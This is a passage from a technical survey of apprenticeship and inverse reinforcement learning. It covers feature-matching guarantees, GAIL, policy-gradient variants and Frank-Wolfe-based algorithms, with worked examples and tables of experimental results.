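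The theorem still holds, but this example falls outside its assumption that the weights on the recorded features have a length of at most 1. The true reward here puts a weight of 10 on the first recorded feature. For any weights, the performance gap is at most ‖w‖₂ times the distance, and 10 × 0.045 is exactly the gap of 0.45. The objection is therefore about how to interpret ε, since a designer who doesn't know the length of the true weight vector can't tell whether a distance of 0.045 is small.

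A smaller tolerance solves the problem but requires more rounds. In these units, a tolerance of 0.01 limits the loss to 0.1. The smaller tolerance needn't require more demonstrations, because a feature that ranges from 0 to 0.1 has a tenth of the sampling error, so Hoeffding's inequality gives the same number of trajectories as before.

Syed's partial remedy for the game-theoretic version is to break ties among the solutions by their second-worst feature, then their third-worst, and so on. Syed proves that the resulting policy remains a solution after a change of units if the features tied for worst all change in the same way and still have the smallest advantage afterwards. For the weak expert, whose two features tie at an advantage of 0.3, the condition fails if the designer rescales only one of them.

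Neu and Szepesvári proposed a different method, which adjusts the reward until the policy planned for it chooses actions with nearly the same probabilities as the expert. One version uses natural gradients, whose direction does not depend on how the designer parameterises the reward. They compared it with the maximum margin method on 10-by-10 grids with five features and ten demonstrations of 100 steps. The table shows the average squared error in the action probabilities.

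| Features | Maximum margin | Natural gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.047 | 0.005 |
| Mixed by a random matrix | 0.070 | 0.000 |
| With random noise added | 0.247 | 0.016 |

They concluded that the maximum margin method suffers badly when the features are transformed. The table supports this only weakly, since the method's error on the original features already had a standard deviation of 0.148. The larger rise in the third row comes from representation error, because the noisy features can no longer express the true reward. The measure also favours their method, which minimises this kind of error directly, whereas feature matching aims at equal reward, which different actions can also earn.

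### Many policies with the same totals

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many policies, and many mixtures of policies, can have the same feature totals, and that the 2004 method has no rule for choosing among them.

In the three-action example, each point of the triangle comes from only one set of action probabilities. But if we add a fourth action d that leads to a state with features (0.6, 0.4), a learner can match the mixing expert by always taking d, by splitting 60/40 between a and b, or by any blend of the two. The demonstrations show that the expert never takes d, but the learner loses this information when it reduces them to two totals.

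If the reward is linear in the features, the choice makes no difference to the reward earned. It matters if the features are incomplete, because the state behind d may be worse than its features indicate. A policy can then match the feature expectations exactly and still lose reward.

It also matters if the goal is to predict the expert. Ziebart and colleagues wanted to predict the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, and two models with equal totals can give very different probabilities for a particular street. They chose the matching distribution over paths with the highest entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the totals require. In the example, this gives a single distribution of about 40% a, 26% b and 34% d, but it still differs from what the expert does.

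### Estimates from too few demonstrations

Boularias and Chaib-Draa (2010), in *Bootstrapping Apprenticeship Learning*, objected to the estimate of μ_E. With few demonstrations, a plain average can be far from the true totals, especially when actions have random outcomes. The average also covers a finite number of steps, while the learner's totals cover an infinite number, and it doesn't use the transition probabilities, even though the learner knows them.

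They proposed to fill in the expert's missing behaviour. In states that appear in the demonstrations, the learner uses the expert's observed actions. In all other states, it assumes the expert acts optimally for the current guess at the reward. This gives a complete policy, whose feature totals the learner can compute exactly.

Bootstrapping has also been applied to maximum margin planning, a 2006 method by Ratliff and colleagues that looks for a reward under which the expert beats other policies by a margin that grows with the number of actions on which they differ. Bootstrapping requires two planner calls per round instead of one and makes the optimisation problem non-convex, so the method may stop at a solution that is only locally best.

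LPAL has no current guess at the reward, so its version takes each feature separately and replaces the expert's total for that feature with the largest total that any policy consistent with the demonstrations could reach. The resulting guarantee is valid but often weak, because there may be no policy that reaches all these maxima at once.

The test used grids where moves succeeded 90% of the time, with ten demonstrations of 50 steps. The table gives the average reward per step for some of the grids. "Neighbours" is a simple form of cloning that copies the expert's most common action in the nearest demonstrated states. MMP stands for maximum margin planning.

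| Grid | Regions | Expert | Neighbours | MMP | MMP, bootstrapped | LPAL | LPAL, bootstrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| 16 × 16 | 256 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 24 × 24 | 64 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| 24 × 24 | 576 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Boularias and Chaib-Draa attribute the near-zero scores of the two standard methods to the small number of demonstrations. For LPAL, their short length may matter as much. At γ = 0.99, for example, the first 50 steps account for only 39% of the discounted total. LPAL could match the expert's truncated total in every region and still have about 60% of its discounted visits left. Because it maximises the smallest advantage, it would spread those visits as evenly as possible over all regions, rewarded or not. Longer demonstrations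 would correct this, even with only ten of them.

Bootstrapping did not help on the 24 × 24 grid with 576 regions. Boularias and Chaib-Draa explain that every cell had its own feature, so the demonstrations gave too little information about the reward in cells the expert never visited. The 16 × 16 grid with 256 regions also had one feature per cell, yet bootstrapping improved both methods there, perhaps because ten demonstrations cover more of a smaller grid. The neighbour method did well on every grid, since adjacent cells usually have the same best action.

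Two simulated racetracks were harder for it, because cars in neighbouring states may need to do different things. Standard maximum margin planning also did well on the first track, where every run began at the same point, because the demonstrations covered most of the states a car could reach. On the second track, where starting positions were random, only the bootstrapped version came close to the expert.

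These gains require an expert who is nearly optimal and always takes the same action in a given state. The 2004 guarantee requires neither condition. The mixing expert breaks the second condition in the start state, where no deterministic policy agrees with all the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues mention that the noise can be reduced without assuming a deterministic expert, by fitting a maximum-entropy policy to the rough totals, running it in the known environment, and using the totals it produces as a better estimate.

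## 2016: policy gradients and large state spaces

The projection method and MWAL solve a complete planning problem in every round. LPAL solves only one problem, but it needs every transition probability and a variable for each state-action pair. These requirements can't be met for a simulated humanoid robot whose state is a list of 376 real numbers. The 2007 guarantee allows for a planner that falls short of optimal by ε_P, but the guarantee is useless if the designer can't bound ε_P.

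*Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (Ho, Gupta and Ermon, 2016) dropped the planner. Its learner improves a single policy, such as a neural network, in small steps, and requires only sampled trajectories from the expert and from its own policy.

### One objective for the earlier methods

Ho and colleagues work with costs, which are negative rewards. Let C be a class of cost functions and η^c(π) the expected discounted total cost of π under c. The learner minimises

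δ_C(π) = max over c in C of [ η^c(π) − η^c(π_E) ].

If δ_C(π) is zero or negative, the learner does at least as well as the expert under every cost in the class. If it is positive, it is the largest amount by which the learner does worse than the expert under any cost in the class. For linear costs c = −w·φ, the bracket equals w·(μ_E − μ(π)), so choosing the class means choosing which weights w to allow.

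If w can be anywhere in the Euclidean ball ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, the worst weights are the unit vector that points from the learner to the expert:

w* = (μ_E − μ(π)) / ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖₂, which gives δ = ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖₂.

Minimising this distance is the 2004 problem.

If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, they form a simplex. As in the 2007 game, the worst w* puts all the weight on the feature where the learner compares worst, so

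δ = max over i of [ μ_E(i) − μᵢ(π) ].

δ is the learner's smallest advantage with the sign reversed, so its lowest possible value is −v*. MWAL and LPAL both minimise δ. Ho and colleagues kept both classes and changed only the search for a policy.

### The gradient

Let θ stand for the policy's parameters. Changing θ changes the learner's feature totals and may also change the worst weights. But w* is already a maximum, so a small shift in it has no first-order effect on δ. The gradient is therefore the same as if w* were constant:

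∇δ = −∇[ w*·μ(π_θ) ].

With w* held constant, w*·φ is an ordinary reward, and the standard policy-gradient formula applies:

∇[ w*·μ(π_θ) ] = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) · Q(sₜ, aₜ) ].

Here Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A step along this gradient makes actions with a high Q more likely. The learner can estimate the right side from its own trajectories without knowing the transition probabilities.

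The mixing expert is at (0.6, 0.4), and a learner that starts with probability 1/3 on each action is at (0.4, 0.4). The learner falls short only on the first feature, so both classes give w* = (1, 0). The reward is then 1 for a, 0 for b and 0.2 for c. If the policy stores one number per action and chooses actions in proportion to the exponentials of these numbers, a gradient step of size 1 raises the probability of a to 40% and lowers b to 29% and c to 31%. This reduces the distance to the expert from 0.2 to 0.144, whereas a planner given the same reward would choose "always a", at a distance of 0.566.

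The next weights are (0.94, 0.34) under the ball constraint. Under the simplex constraint, they stay at (1, 0) for one more step and then jump to (0, 1), because the second feature by then has the larger shortfall. When the two shortfalls are equal, w* is not unique and the gradient may not exist. The best policy against the weak expert has equal shortfalls.

### IM-REINFORCE and IM-TRPO

IM-REINFORCE takes its name from REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm from 1992. It repeats four steps:

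1. Run the current policy and record trajectories.
2. Average their discounted feature totals, and compute w* from the difference between these and the expert's.
3. Score each recorded action by the discounted reward w*·φ that followed it.
4. Estimate the gradient from these scores and take a step.

The estimates are very noisy. Small steps make learning slow, and larger ones can make it diverge.

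IM-TRPO adapts trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2015. TRPO limits how much the action probabilities can change in one step, on average over the visited states. Within this limit the steps can be large, so the worst weights may change during a step. IM-TRPO keeps recomputing them, using an estimate of the new policy's feature totals:

μ(π_θ) ≈ μ(π₀) + E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ) − 1 ) · m(sₜ, aₜ) ].

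The expectation is over trajectories from π₀, the policy before the step. The vector m(s, a) gives the expected discounted feature totals after taking a in s. For the ball, w* is the unit vector from this estimate to μ_E. The calculation reuses the old trajectories, so it adds almost no running time. In one test, an iteration took 8 to 9 seconds, the same as ordinary TRPO with a known reward.

Schulman and colleagues had proved that, for any single cost, the new policy's total cost is at most a local approximation plus a penalty for changing the policy. The penalty can be the same for every cost in the class, so the largest of these bounds also bounds δ, and a step that lowers it can't increase δ. IM-TRPO limits the average change over states, while the proof uses the largest change, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it.

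### What the learner gives up

δ is convex in the visit counts, so a local minimum over them is also a global one, but δ generally isn't convex in θ. Suppose the policy in the three-action example has one parameter, which moves probability gradually from a to c and then from c to b, so that it can never mix a with b. A learner that starts at b stops at 88% c and 12% b, a distance of 0.437 from the mixing expert. The best policy it could represent is 41% a and 59% c, at a distance of 0.291. To get there, it would have to pass through "always c", where the distance rises to 0.447.

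Ho and colleagues therefore guarantee only a local minimum. The final value of δ still bounds the performance gap for every reward in the class, apart from sampling error, so a designer can tell when the result is good. But the algorithm is no longer guaranteed to find a good policy or to finish within a known number of rounds.

Local minima did little harm on 64-by-64 gridworlds. Across 40 trials per test, IM-REINFORCE with the simplex class reached at least 98% of the performance of LPAL, which finds the global optimum. On a grid with 65,536 states, it took about 4 minutes, while LPAL took an average of 10. IM-REINFORCE calculated exact gradients from the known transition probabilities in these tests, so they did not measure the effect of sampling noise.

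The other tests were model-free and used the ball. In one, an agent moved around a plane, catching or avoiding coloured targets that it detected with 5, 10 or 20 sensors. The true cost was a linear combination of the learner's own features, so the learner could represent it exactly. From 25 demonstrations of 500 steps each, IM-TRPO imitated the expert almost perfectly with all three sensor counts, while IM-REINFORCE did much worse. In another navigation task, IM-TRPO matched the expert's true cost, as did CIOC, a 2012 method by Levine and Koltun that requires a full model of the dynamics.

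The last test was a highway simulator with human demonstrations. IM-TRPO's policy saw only 610 sensor readings, while CIOC had the full state.

| Style | Measure | Human | IM-TRPO | CIOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Average speed (km/h) | 158.2 | 147.8 | 158.1 |
| | Seconds behind other cars | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| | Seconds in front of other cars | 16.7 | 9.2 | 12.5 |
| Evasive | Average speed (km/h) | 149.5 | 110.4 | 150.1 |
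| | Seconds behind other cars | 4.5 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| | Seconds in front of other cars | 2.8 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Tailgater | Average speed (km/h) | 115.3 | 97.6 | 97.5 |
| | Seconds behind other cars | 99.5 | 71.4 | 111.0 |
| | Seconds in front of other cars | 7.0 | 12.3 | 0.0 |

Ho and colleagues call the learned driving human-like. The styles are recognisable, but the learned evasive driver is 39 km/h slower than the human, and the learned tailgater spends 28 fewer seconds behind other cars.

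### Replacing the features with a classifier

Later that year, Ho and Ermon removed the feature list in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). They argued that a linear class fails if none of its cost functions explains the expert's behaviour, which is likely unless the designer chooses the features very carefully.

Their method, GAIL, replaces the strict limit on costs with a regulariser ψ(c), a penalty that depends on the cost function. They proved that inverse reinforcement learning with this penalty, followed by reinforcement learning on the resulting cost, produces the policy that minimises

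ψ*(x_π − x_E) − H(π), where ψ*(d) = max over c of [ Σ c(s, a) d(s, a) − ψ(c) ].

Here x_π and x_E are the occupancy measures of the learner and the expert, and H(π) is an entropy term that favours random policies. If ψ is zero inside C and infinite outside it, ψ* is δ_C, and the problem is apprenticeship learning with an entropy bonus. If ψ is zero everywhere, the learner has to match every visit count exactly. With few demonstrations this is a bad target, because the learner could never enter a state missing from the data.

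GAIL's penalty lies between these extremes. It allows any cost function that is negative everywhere, but heavily penalises costs close to zero on the expert's own data. With this choice, ψ* becomes the best score of a classifier D, where D(s, a) is the probability it assigns to a pair having come from the expert:

max over D of E_expert[ log D(s, a) ] + E_learner[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ].

The best classifier is D = x_E / (x_E + x_π). Substituting it gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence, up to a constant. This divergence measures the difference between two distributions and is zero only when they are equal.

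In practice, the classifier D and the policy are both neural networks. GAIL alternates between a gradient step that improves D and a TRPO step that updates the policy using the reward −log(1 − D). Generative adversarial networks (GANs) learn to produce realistic images in much the same way, with one network generating images and another trained to distinguish them from real ones.

For the mixing expert and a learner that takes each action a third of the time, the best classifier gives D = 0.64 for a, 0.55 for b and 0 for c. The corresponding rewards are 1.03, 0.79 and 0. The linear reward (1, 0) had ranked c above b, although the expert never takes c. The extra action d, whose features equal the expert's totals, would also get a reward of 0, so a learner that always takes d would no longer count as matching the expert.

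Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and with the earlier policy-gradient method for both linear classes. The table shows average returns on simulated control tasks with the fewest demonstrations tested. Each demonstration was about 50 state-action pairs long.

| Task | Demonstrations | Expert | Cloning | Ball | Simplex | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 | 200 | 72 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
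| HalfCheetah | 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 |
| Hopper | 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 |
| Walker | 4 | 6,717 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 |
| Ant | 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 |

On Ant, both linear classes did worse than random actions, which score −70. More data didn't help them on HalfCheetah. With 25 demonstrations, the ball scored 502 and the simplex 870, while cloning rose to 3,719. These results suggest that the features were the problem, though poor local minima could also explain them. On Reacher, an arm-control task, GAIL did worse than random actions when it had four demonstrations and no entropy bonus. It scored −67, compared with −43 for random actions and −11 for cloning.

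GAIL also needed 25 million simulated steps on most of the larger tasks and 75 million on Humanoid. According to Ho and Ermon, this is comparable to what TRPO needed to train the experts from the true reward.

### What happened to the guarantee

Without a feature list, the guarantee for linear rewards no longer applies, but in principle a stronger one replaces it. In *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, Xu, Li and Yu (2020) proved that for any bounded reward, linear or not, the performance gap is at most a constant times √ε/(1−γ), where ε bounds the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, each scaled to add up to 1. For rewards between −1 and 1, the constant is about 2.8, so with γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 requires a divergence below 0.00125, out of a possible maximum of 0.69.

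A learner can't measure this divergence from a finite set of demonstrations. In a continuous state space, an unrestricted classifier could memorise the demonstrated pairs and label everything else as the learner's. The measured divergence would then be at its maximum, however good the imitation. GAIL depends on the classifier network being too limited to do this.

Xu and colleagues therefore analyse a different quantity, the largest difference in average output that any network in the classifier's class can produce between expert and learner. This is the cost-class objective again, with the networks in place of the weighted sums. A richer class covers more rewards but needs more demonstrations, just as a longer feature list does. (A 2021 framework treats all such classes as sets of test functions.)

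With linear costs, a formula gives the worst-case weights, so the measured δ is exact for the sampled data. GAIL instead has to train a classifier as its adversary. If the classifier can't tell the learner from the expert, that may be because it is a poor classifier, not because the two behave alike.

### Stability

NIPS accepted the GAIL paper and published its reviews (NIPS, 2016). One referee objected that Ho and Ermon had glossed over how hard GANs are to train, and asked how much the results varied with the networks' random starting values. The published tables show that variation only for the smaller tasks.

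Convergence guarantees are limited. *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning* (2019) proves that alternating gradient steps reach the global solution for linear dynamics with quadratic costs. Guan, Xu and Liang (2020), in *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence*, extended this to general finite MDPs. Their algorithms train the reward nearly to its optimum before each policy step. They also need an objective that is strongly concave in the reward's parameters, which a suitable regulariser can ensure. Without such conditions, training is generally shown to converge only to a stationary point, which may not be a good policy. Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, used control theory to analyse GAIL's training and concluded that it cannot converge to the desired equilibrium. They added a regulariser that reduced oscillation in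 practice.

The largest empirical study found that GAIL-style methods can work very well after enough tuning. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents with different settings. On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant, they got excellent results even without regularising the classifier, although its best learning rate was then over 100 times lower than the policy's. They chose settings using the true reward, which a designer who needs imitation learning doesn't have.

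Orsini and colleagues also found a bias in the reward −log(1 − D). It is always positive, so an agent collects more reward by making the episode last longer. In Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid, the episode ends when the robot falls, so the agent is rewarded for staying upright whether or not it imitates the expert. Correcting for this bias removed the formula's large advantage on such tasks. The bias may explain part of GAIL's lead in the 2016 results, but not its lead on HalfCheetah, where episodes have a fixed length.

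*A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021) gave each method the same, smaller tuning budget and reported much worse results. GAIL scored 13 on Hopper and −863 on HalfCheetah, compared with 1,006 and 509 for behavioural cloning. The best of the newer methods used a fixed similarity function to compare state-action pairs, so it had no classifier to train. Arulkumaran and Lillrank recommend trying non-adversarial methods first. However, their policy optimiser was weak. Even with the true reward, it scored about half as much as the demonstrations on Walker.

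Researchers are still working on the instability. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) trace part of it to the formula that turns the classifier's output into a reward. They used a language model to search for a better formula, and the one they found outperformed GAIL's on tasks outside the search. For legged robots, *PDM* (2026) addresses classifiers that overfit or become too confident early in training.

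Stable training does not guarantee good imitation either. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL to play Klask, a tabletop game, on a simulated robot. The classifier's loss settled at about 0.68, close to the 0.69 expected when it can't tell the learner from the expert, which in theory indicates successful imitation. But the agent played badly, drifting passively towards the centre. The classifier had learned that experts stay near the ball, but its output ranged only from 0.50 to 0.52 as the distance to the ball varied, so the reward barely changed. Sohm and colleagues don't attribute the failure to GAIL in general, because their learner could command speeds five times the expert's limit, which may have distorted the comparison.

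Some recent work returns to the formula for the worst-case reward weights in the ball, which removes the need to train an adversary. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) combines the formula with a policy gradient and learned features.

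## Faster and planner-free algorithms, 2019 to 2025

The policy-gradient methods of 2016 removed the planner but were no longer guaranteed to find a good policy. From 2019, several groups used convex optimisation, first to speed up the 2004 projection method and then to remove the planner while keeping the guarantee.

### The projection method as a Frank-Wolfe algorithm

In 1956 Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published a method for minimising a smooth convex function h over a convex set K. It starts from any point u in K and repeats three steps:

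1. Compute the gradient ∇h(u).
2. Find the point v in K with the smallest ∇h(u)·v.
3. Move u part of the way towards v.

Step 2 replaces h with a linear function, which is often much easier to minimise. The point u never leaves K, because a convex set contains every point between two of its members. Ordinary gradient descent can leave K and then has to find the nearest point inside it. When K is the feature polytope, finding the nearest point is itself the feature-matching problem.

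Zahavy and colleagues take the feature polytope as K and half the squared distance to the expert as h:

h(u) = ½‖u − μ_E‖₂², so ∇h(u) = u − μ_E.

The gradient is the projection method's weight vector w with its sign reversed. Minimising ∇h(u)·v therefore means maximising w·v, which is what the planner does. Minimising h along the line from u towards v gives the projection method's λ, so the two algorithms are identical.

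This removes the logarithm from the 2004 bound on the number of rounds. Let d_t be the distance to the expert after t rounds and R = √k/(1−γ) the largest possible distance in the polytope. The 2004 argument shows that

d_{t+1}² ≤ d_t² (1 − d_t²/R²).

Abbeel and Ng then replaced the d_t in the bracket with ε, which understates the progress in early rounds, when d_t is much larger than ε. Keeping d_t and taking reciprocals gives

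1/d_{t+1}² ≥ 1/d_t² + 1/R²,

because 1/(1−z) is at least 1+z. After t rounds, 1/d_t² is at least t/R², so the distance falls to ε within R²/ε² = k/((1−γ)²ε²) rounds. For k = 64, γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, that is 6,400 rounds instead of 56,000. Zahavy and colleagues use a general theorem on Frank-Wolfe instead. Its constant is four times as large, but it also covers a noisy μ_E outside the polytope.

### Why the mixture zigzags

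The number of rounds does grow with 1/ε². With the mixing expert, the projection method needs about 1,150 rounds to come within 0.01 and would need about 115,000 to come within 0.001.

The expert lies on the edge between a and b, and the mixture approaches it from inside the triangle. After each step, the remaining gap is perpendicular to the direction the mixture just moved. Near the edge, the directions towards a and b are both almost parallel to the edge, so the next step is also nearly perpendicular to the gap and hardly shortens it. The mixture should move directly away from c, but each step can only move it towards a policy that the planner returns.

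Frank-Wolfe is faster when the solution lies in the interior of the set or the set has a curved boundary. Zahavy and colleagues explain that neither condition helps here because the polytope has flat sides, an expert who is optimal for some non-constant reward lies on its boundary, and an estimate of μ_E may lie outside it.

### Away steps

Wolfe proposed a remedy in 1970, which Zahavy and colleagues apply to apprenticeship learning. The algorithm keeps the probability of every policy in its mixture. In each round, it does the following:

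1. Set w = μ_E − μ̄, as before, and call the planner to get the policy with the highest w·μ.
2. Find the policy in the mixture with the lowest w·μ.
3. Compare how far the best policy scores above the mixture with how far the worst scores below it.
4. If the first difference is larger, move towards the best policy. Otherwise move directly away from the worst, which lowers its probability and raises all the others in proportion.

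An away step lowers the worst policy's probability, at most to zero. If the probability reaches zero, the algorithm drops the policy.

For the mixing expert, the first four rounds are the same as in the projection method. In round 5 the algorithm moves away from c, which cuts c's probability from 36% to 3%.

| Round | Step | Distance with away steps | Distance without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Towards b | 0.154 | 0.154 |
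| 5 | Away from c | 0.032 | 0.140 |
| 6 | Towards b | 0.012 | 0.128 |
| 7 | Away from c | 0.004 | 0.120 |
| 8 | Towards b | 0.001 | 0.113 |

From round 5 on, the distance shrinks by a factor of about three per round. The survey *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022) reports that Wolfe conjectured the algorithm would eventually stay on the smallest face of the polytope that contains the solution. Here that face is the edge between a and b. The algorithm never reaches it, because c's probability falls about tenfold every two rounds without becoming zero.

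Optimisers call shrinkage by a constant factor a linear rate. If μ_E is exact, the theorem that Zahavy and colleagues use gives

d_t² ≤ d₀² exp(−ρt), with ρ = C²/(8R²).

C is the polytope's facial distance, which is the smallest distance between any face (a corner, an edge or a larger flat side) and the convex hull of the corners not on that face. For the triangle, C is 0.42, the distance from c to the opposite edge. *An Affine Invariant Linear Convergence Analysis for Frank-Wolfe Algorithms* (2013) proves a rate of this kind by showing that the error shrinks by a fixed factor in every round that doesn't drop a policy. At most half the rounds can drop a policy, because each dropped policy must have been added in an earlier round.

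C is always positive when the number of corners is finite, as *Linearly Convergent Frank-Wolfe with Backtracking Line-Search* (2018) notes for an equivalent quantity. But C can be tiny, because it is never larger than the distance between two corners, and two policies that differ only in a state they almost never visit have nearly the same feature expectations. Once C is less than a few times ε, the new bound is worse than R²/ε². Zahavy and colleagues leave open how to bound C from the properties of the MDP, so a designer can't use the theorem to predict the number of rounds.

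The maximum margin method also converges at a linear rate. *On the Global Linear Convergence of Frank-Wolfe Optimization Variants* (2015) proves this rate for four Frank-Wolfe variants, one of which recalculates the best probabilities for all the listed policies in every round. When that variant minimises squared distance, it is the same as the maximum margin method, which needed only two planner calls for the mixing expert. Away steps avoid the quadratic program that the maximum margin method solves.

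MWAL's guarantee can't improve in this way. It depends on the regret of the player who chooses the weights, and no algorithm can keep regret below the order of √T over T rounds against an arbitrary opponent. *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2022) cites this as a standard result. The average regret per round falls only as 1/√T, so guaranteeing an error of ε takes about 1/ε² rounds. This limits what the regret argument can prove, but MWAL can do better on a particular problem, as it did with its exact 60/40 split for the mixing expert. Away steps solve only the matching problem, so they don't offer MWAL's chance of beating the expert.

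### Sampling the learner's own behaviour

All of this assumes that the learner's feature expectations are known exactly. A learner with only a simulator has to estimate them from trajectories, so Zahavy and colleagues also give a stochastic version without away steps. The number of trajectories sampled in each round grows with the square of the round number, which keeps the estimates accurate enough for the ordinary Frank-Wolfe bound to hold on average. The total over T rounds then grows as T³, and since T grows as 1/ε², halving ε requires about 64 times as many trajectories.

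Their experiments compared the projection method with and without away steps, using Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, as the planner. They ran 100 rounds on a 5-by-5 grid, estimating feature expectations from 300 trajectories of 50 steps, and 50 rounds on a three-lane driving simulator, using 1,000 trajectories of 40 steps. Averaged over ten runs, the method did clearly better with away steps in both settings, and the advantage grew when they gave the planner and the estimates more computation.

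That pattern fits the theory, since noise hides the benefit of fast convergence. Noise in the estimate of μ_E has the same effect. If a designer has only enough demonstrations to estimate μ_E to within 0.1, bringing the mixture within 0.001 of the estimate gains almost nothing.

### Convex programs with fewer variables

LPAL needs no planner, but it has one variable per state-action pair. *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* (Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros, 2021), first presented at a 2019 workshop, reduced this number by assuming that a good policy's visit counts are close to a weighted sum of d chosen basis functions. The learner then searches for the d weights θ, however many states there are.

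They allow each reward weight to be anywhere between −1 and 1, so the worst-case gap is the sum of the absolute differences between the learner's and the expert's feature totals. A weighted sum of basis functions may violate the conditions for an occupancy measure, either by giving some pairs negative visits or by breaking the flow constraints. The learner therefore minimises

gap + (1/ε) · (total negative visits + total flow violation).

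Each round, the algorithm samples one state-action pair and one state, weights them by how rarely it samples them, and takes a small step along the resulting estimate of the penalty's gradient. This avoids going through every state to compute the gradient exactly. The algorithm averages θ over all rounds and chooses actions in proportion to their estimated visits, ignoring negative estimates.

With high probability, the learner's gap is at most the gap of any candidate θ, plus one term proportional to ε and another of about 1/ε times the candidate's violation. The basis functions must therefore include a good policy whose violation is only about ε². The bound does not depend explicitly on the number of states, but the number of rounds required grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, because the penalty makes the sampled gradients larger as ε shrinks. The updates also require the transition probabilities of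 every state-action pair that can lead to the sampled state.

In the 2021 paper that also analysed LPAL's dual, Kamoutsi and colleagues replaced these probabilities with a simulator that can start from any state-action pair and return a random next state. They wrote the linear program as a game with three sets of variables. The algorithm adjusts the visit counts to lower the gap and the reward weights to raise it, while a value function penalises violations of the flow constraints. It updates all three by mirror descent, a form of gradient descent that measures step size in a way suited to the variables. MWAL's multiplicative update is the version of mirror descent used for probabilities.

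With m demonstrations, the performance gap after N rounds is at most of order 1/√N + 1/√m, plus an error that depends on how well linear functions can represent the visit counts and values. The number of simulator calls grows linearly with the number of basis functions. Because the game is linear in each set of variables, this algorithm can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, unlike the policy-gradient methods.

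### Learning while acting

Some simulators can start in any state, but a robot learning in the real world has to run whole episodes, and its mistakes along the way can do harm. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (Shani, Zahavy and Mannor, 2021) therefore measures performance during learning. It defines the regret over K episodes as the learner's total excess cost over the expert, under the fixed cost function that makes that total largest.

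Their setting has S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and unknown transition probabilities. The true cost can be any function with values between 0 and 1, which amounts to one feature for each state, action and time step. After each episode, the learner updates its model of the environment and then makes one change to the policy and one to the cost:

π_new(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · exp(−η Q(s, a))

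c_new(s, a) = c(s, a) + η′ (x_π(s, a) − x_E(s, a)), cut off at 0 and 1.

Here η and η′ are step sizes, and x_π and x_E are estimated visit counts. Q is the expected cost of an action under the current policy, so actions with lower Q become more likely. The cost of a state-action pair rises when the learner visits it more often than the expert does. Both updates are mirror descent, and neither requires solving an MDP. To encourage exploration, the algorithm subtracts a bonus from the cost of pairs it has rarely tried.

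With N demonstrations, the regret is at most of order

√(H⁴S²AK) + K√(H³SA/N).

The proof adds the regret of the policy updates, the regret of the cost updates and the error in the expert's visit counts. Dividing by K gives the average gap per episode. The combined regret term then falls as 1/√K, but only more demonstrations can reduce the error in the visit counts. In the worst case, with 100 states, four actions and 20 steps, reducing each of these two terms to 1 takes about 6.4 billion episodes and 3.2 million demonstrations, ignoring constants and logarithms.

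Abbeel and Ng argued in 2005 that a learner with an expert to follow doesn't need to explore, but their guarantee requires on the order of 1/ε³ demonstrations. Shani and colleagues say that with fewer demonstrations, the learner has to find out for itself how to return to the expert's path. In their test on a small MDP, the exploration bonus lowered regret for every number of demonstrations they tried, even when they used the demonstrations to initialise the model.

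They also built a neural-network version and compared it with GAIL on simulated control tasks, using ten demonstrations per task. It outperformed GAIL, and cost functions linear in the state features did almost as well as a neural network. Ho and Ermon had blamed the failures of linear cost functions on the limited cost class. The new result suggests that the optimiser was at least partly responsible, though the two experiments used different data. GAIL's poor score on Humanoid is less informative, since Ho and Ermon had given it more demonstrations and more training on that task.

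### Proximal-point imitation learning

Taking one small step for each player avoids the planner but brings back the 1/ε² rate. Viano, Kamoutsi and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Point Imitation Learning*, take larger steps. Let f(x) be the worst-case gap for visit counts x. In each round, a proximal-point method chooses the x that minimises

f(x) + D(x, x_k)/η,

where x_k is the previous choice and D measures how much the two differ. Suppose the learner solves this exactly, and x* is the best possible choice. For a suitable D, the standard analysis gives

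f(x_{k+1}) − f(x*) ≤ [ D(x*, x_k) − D(x*, x_{k+1}) ] / η.

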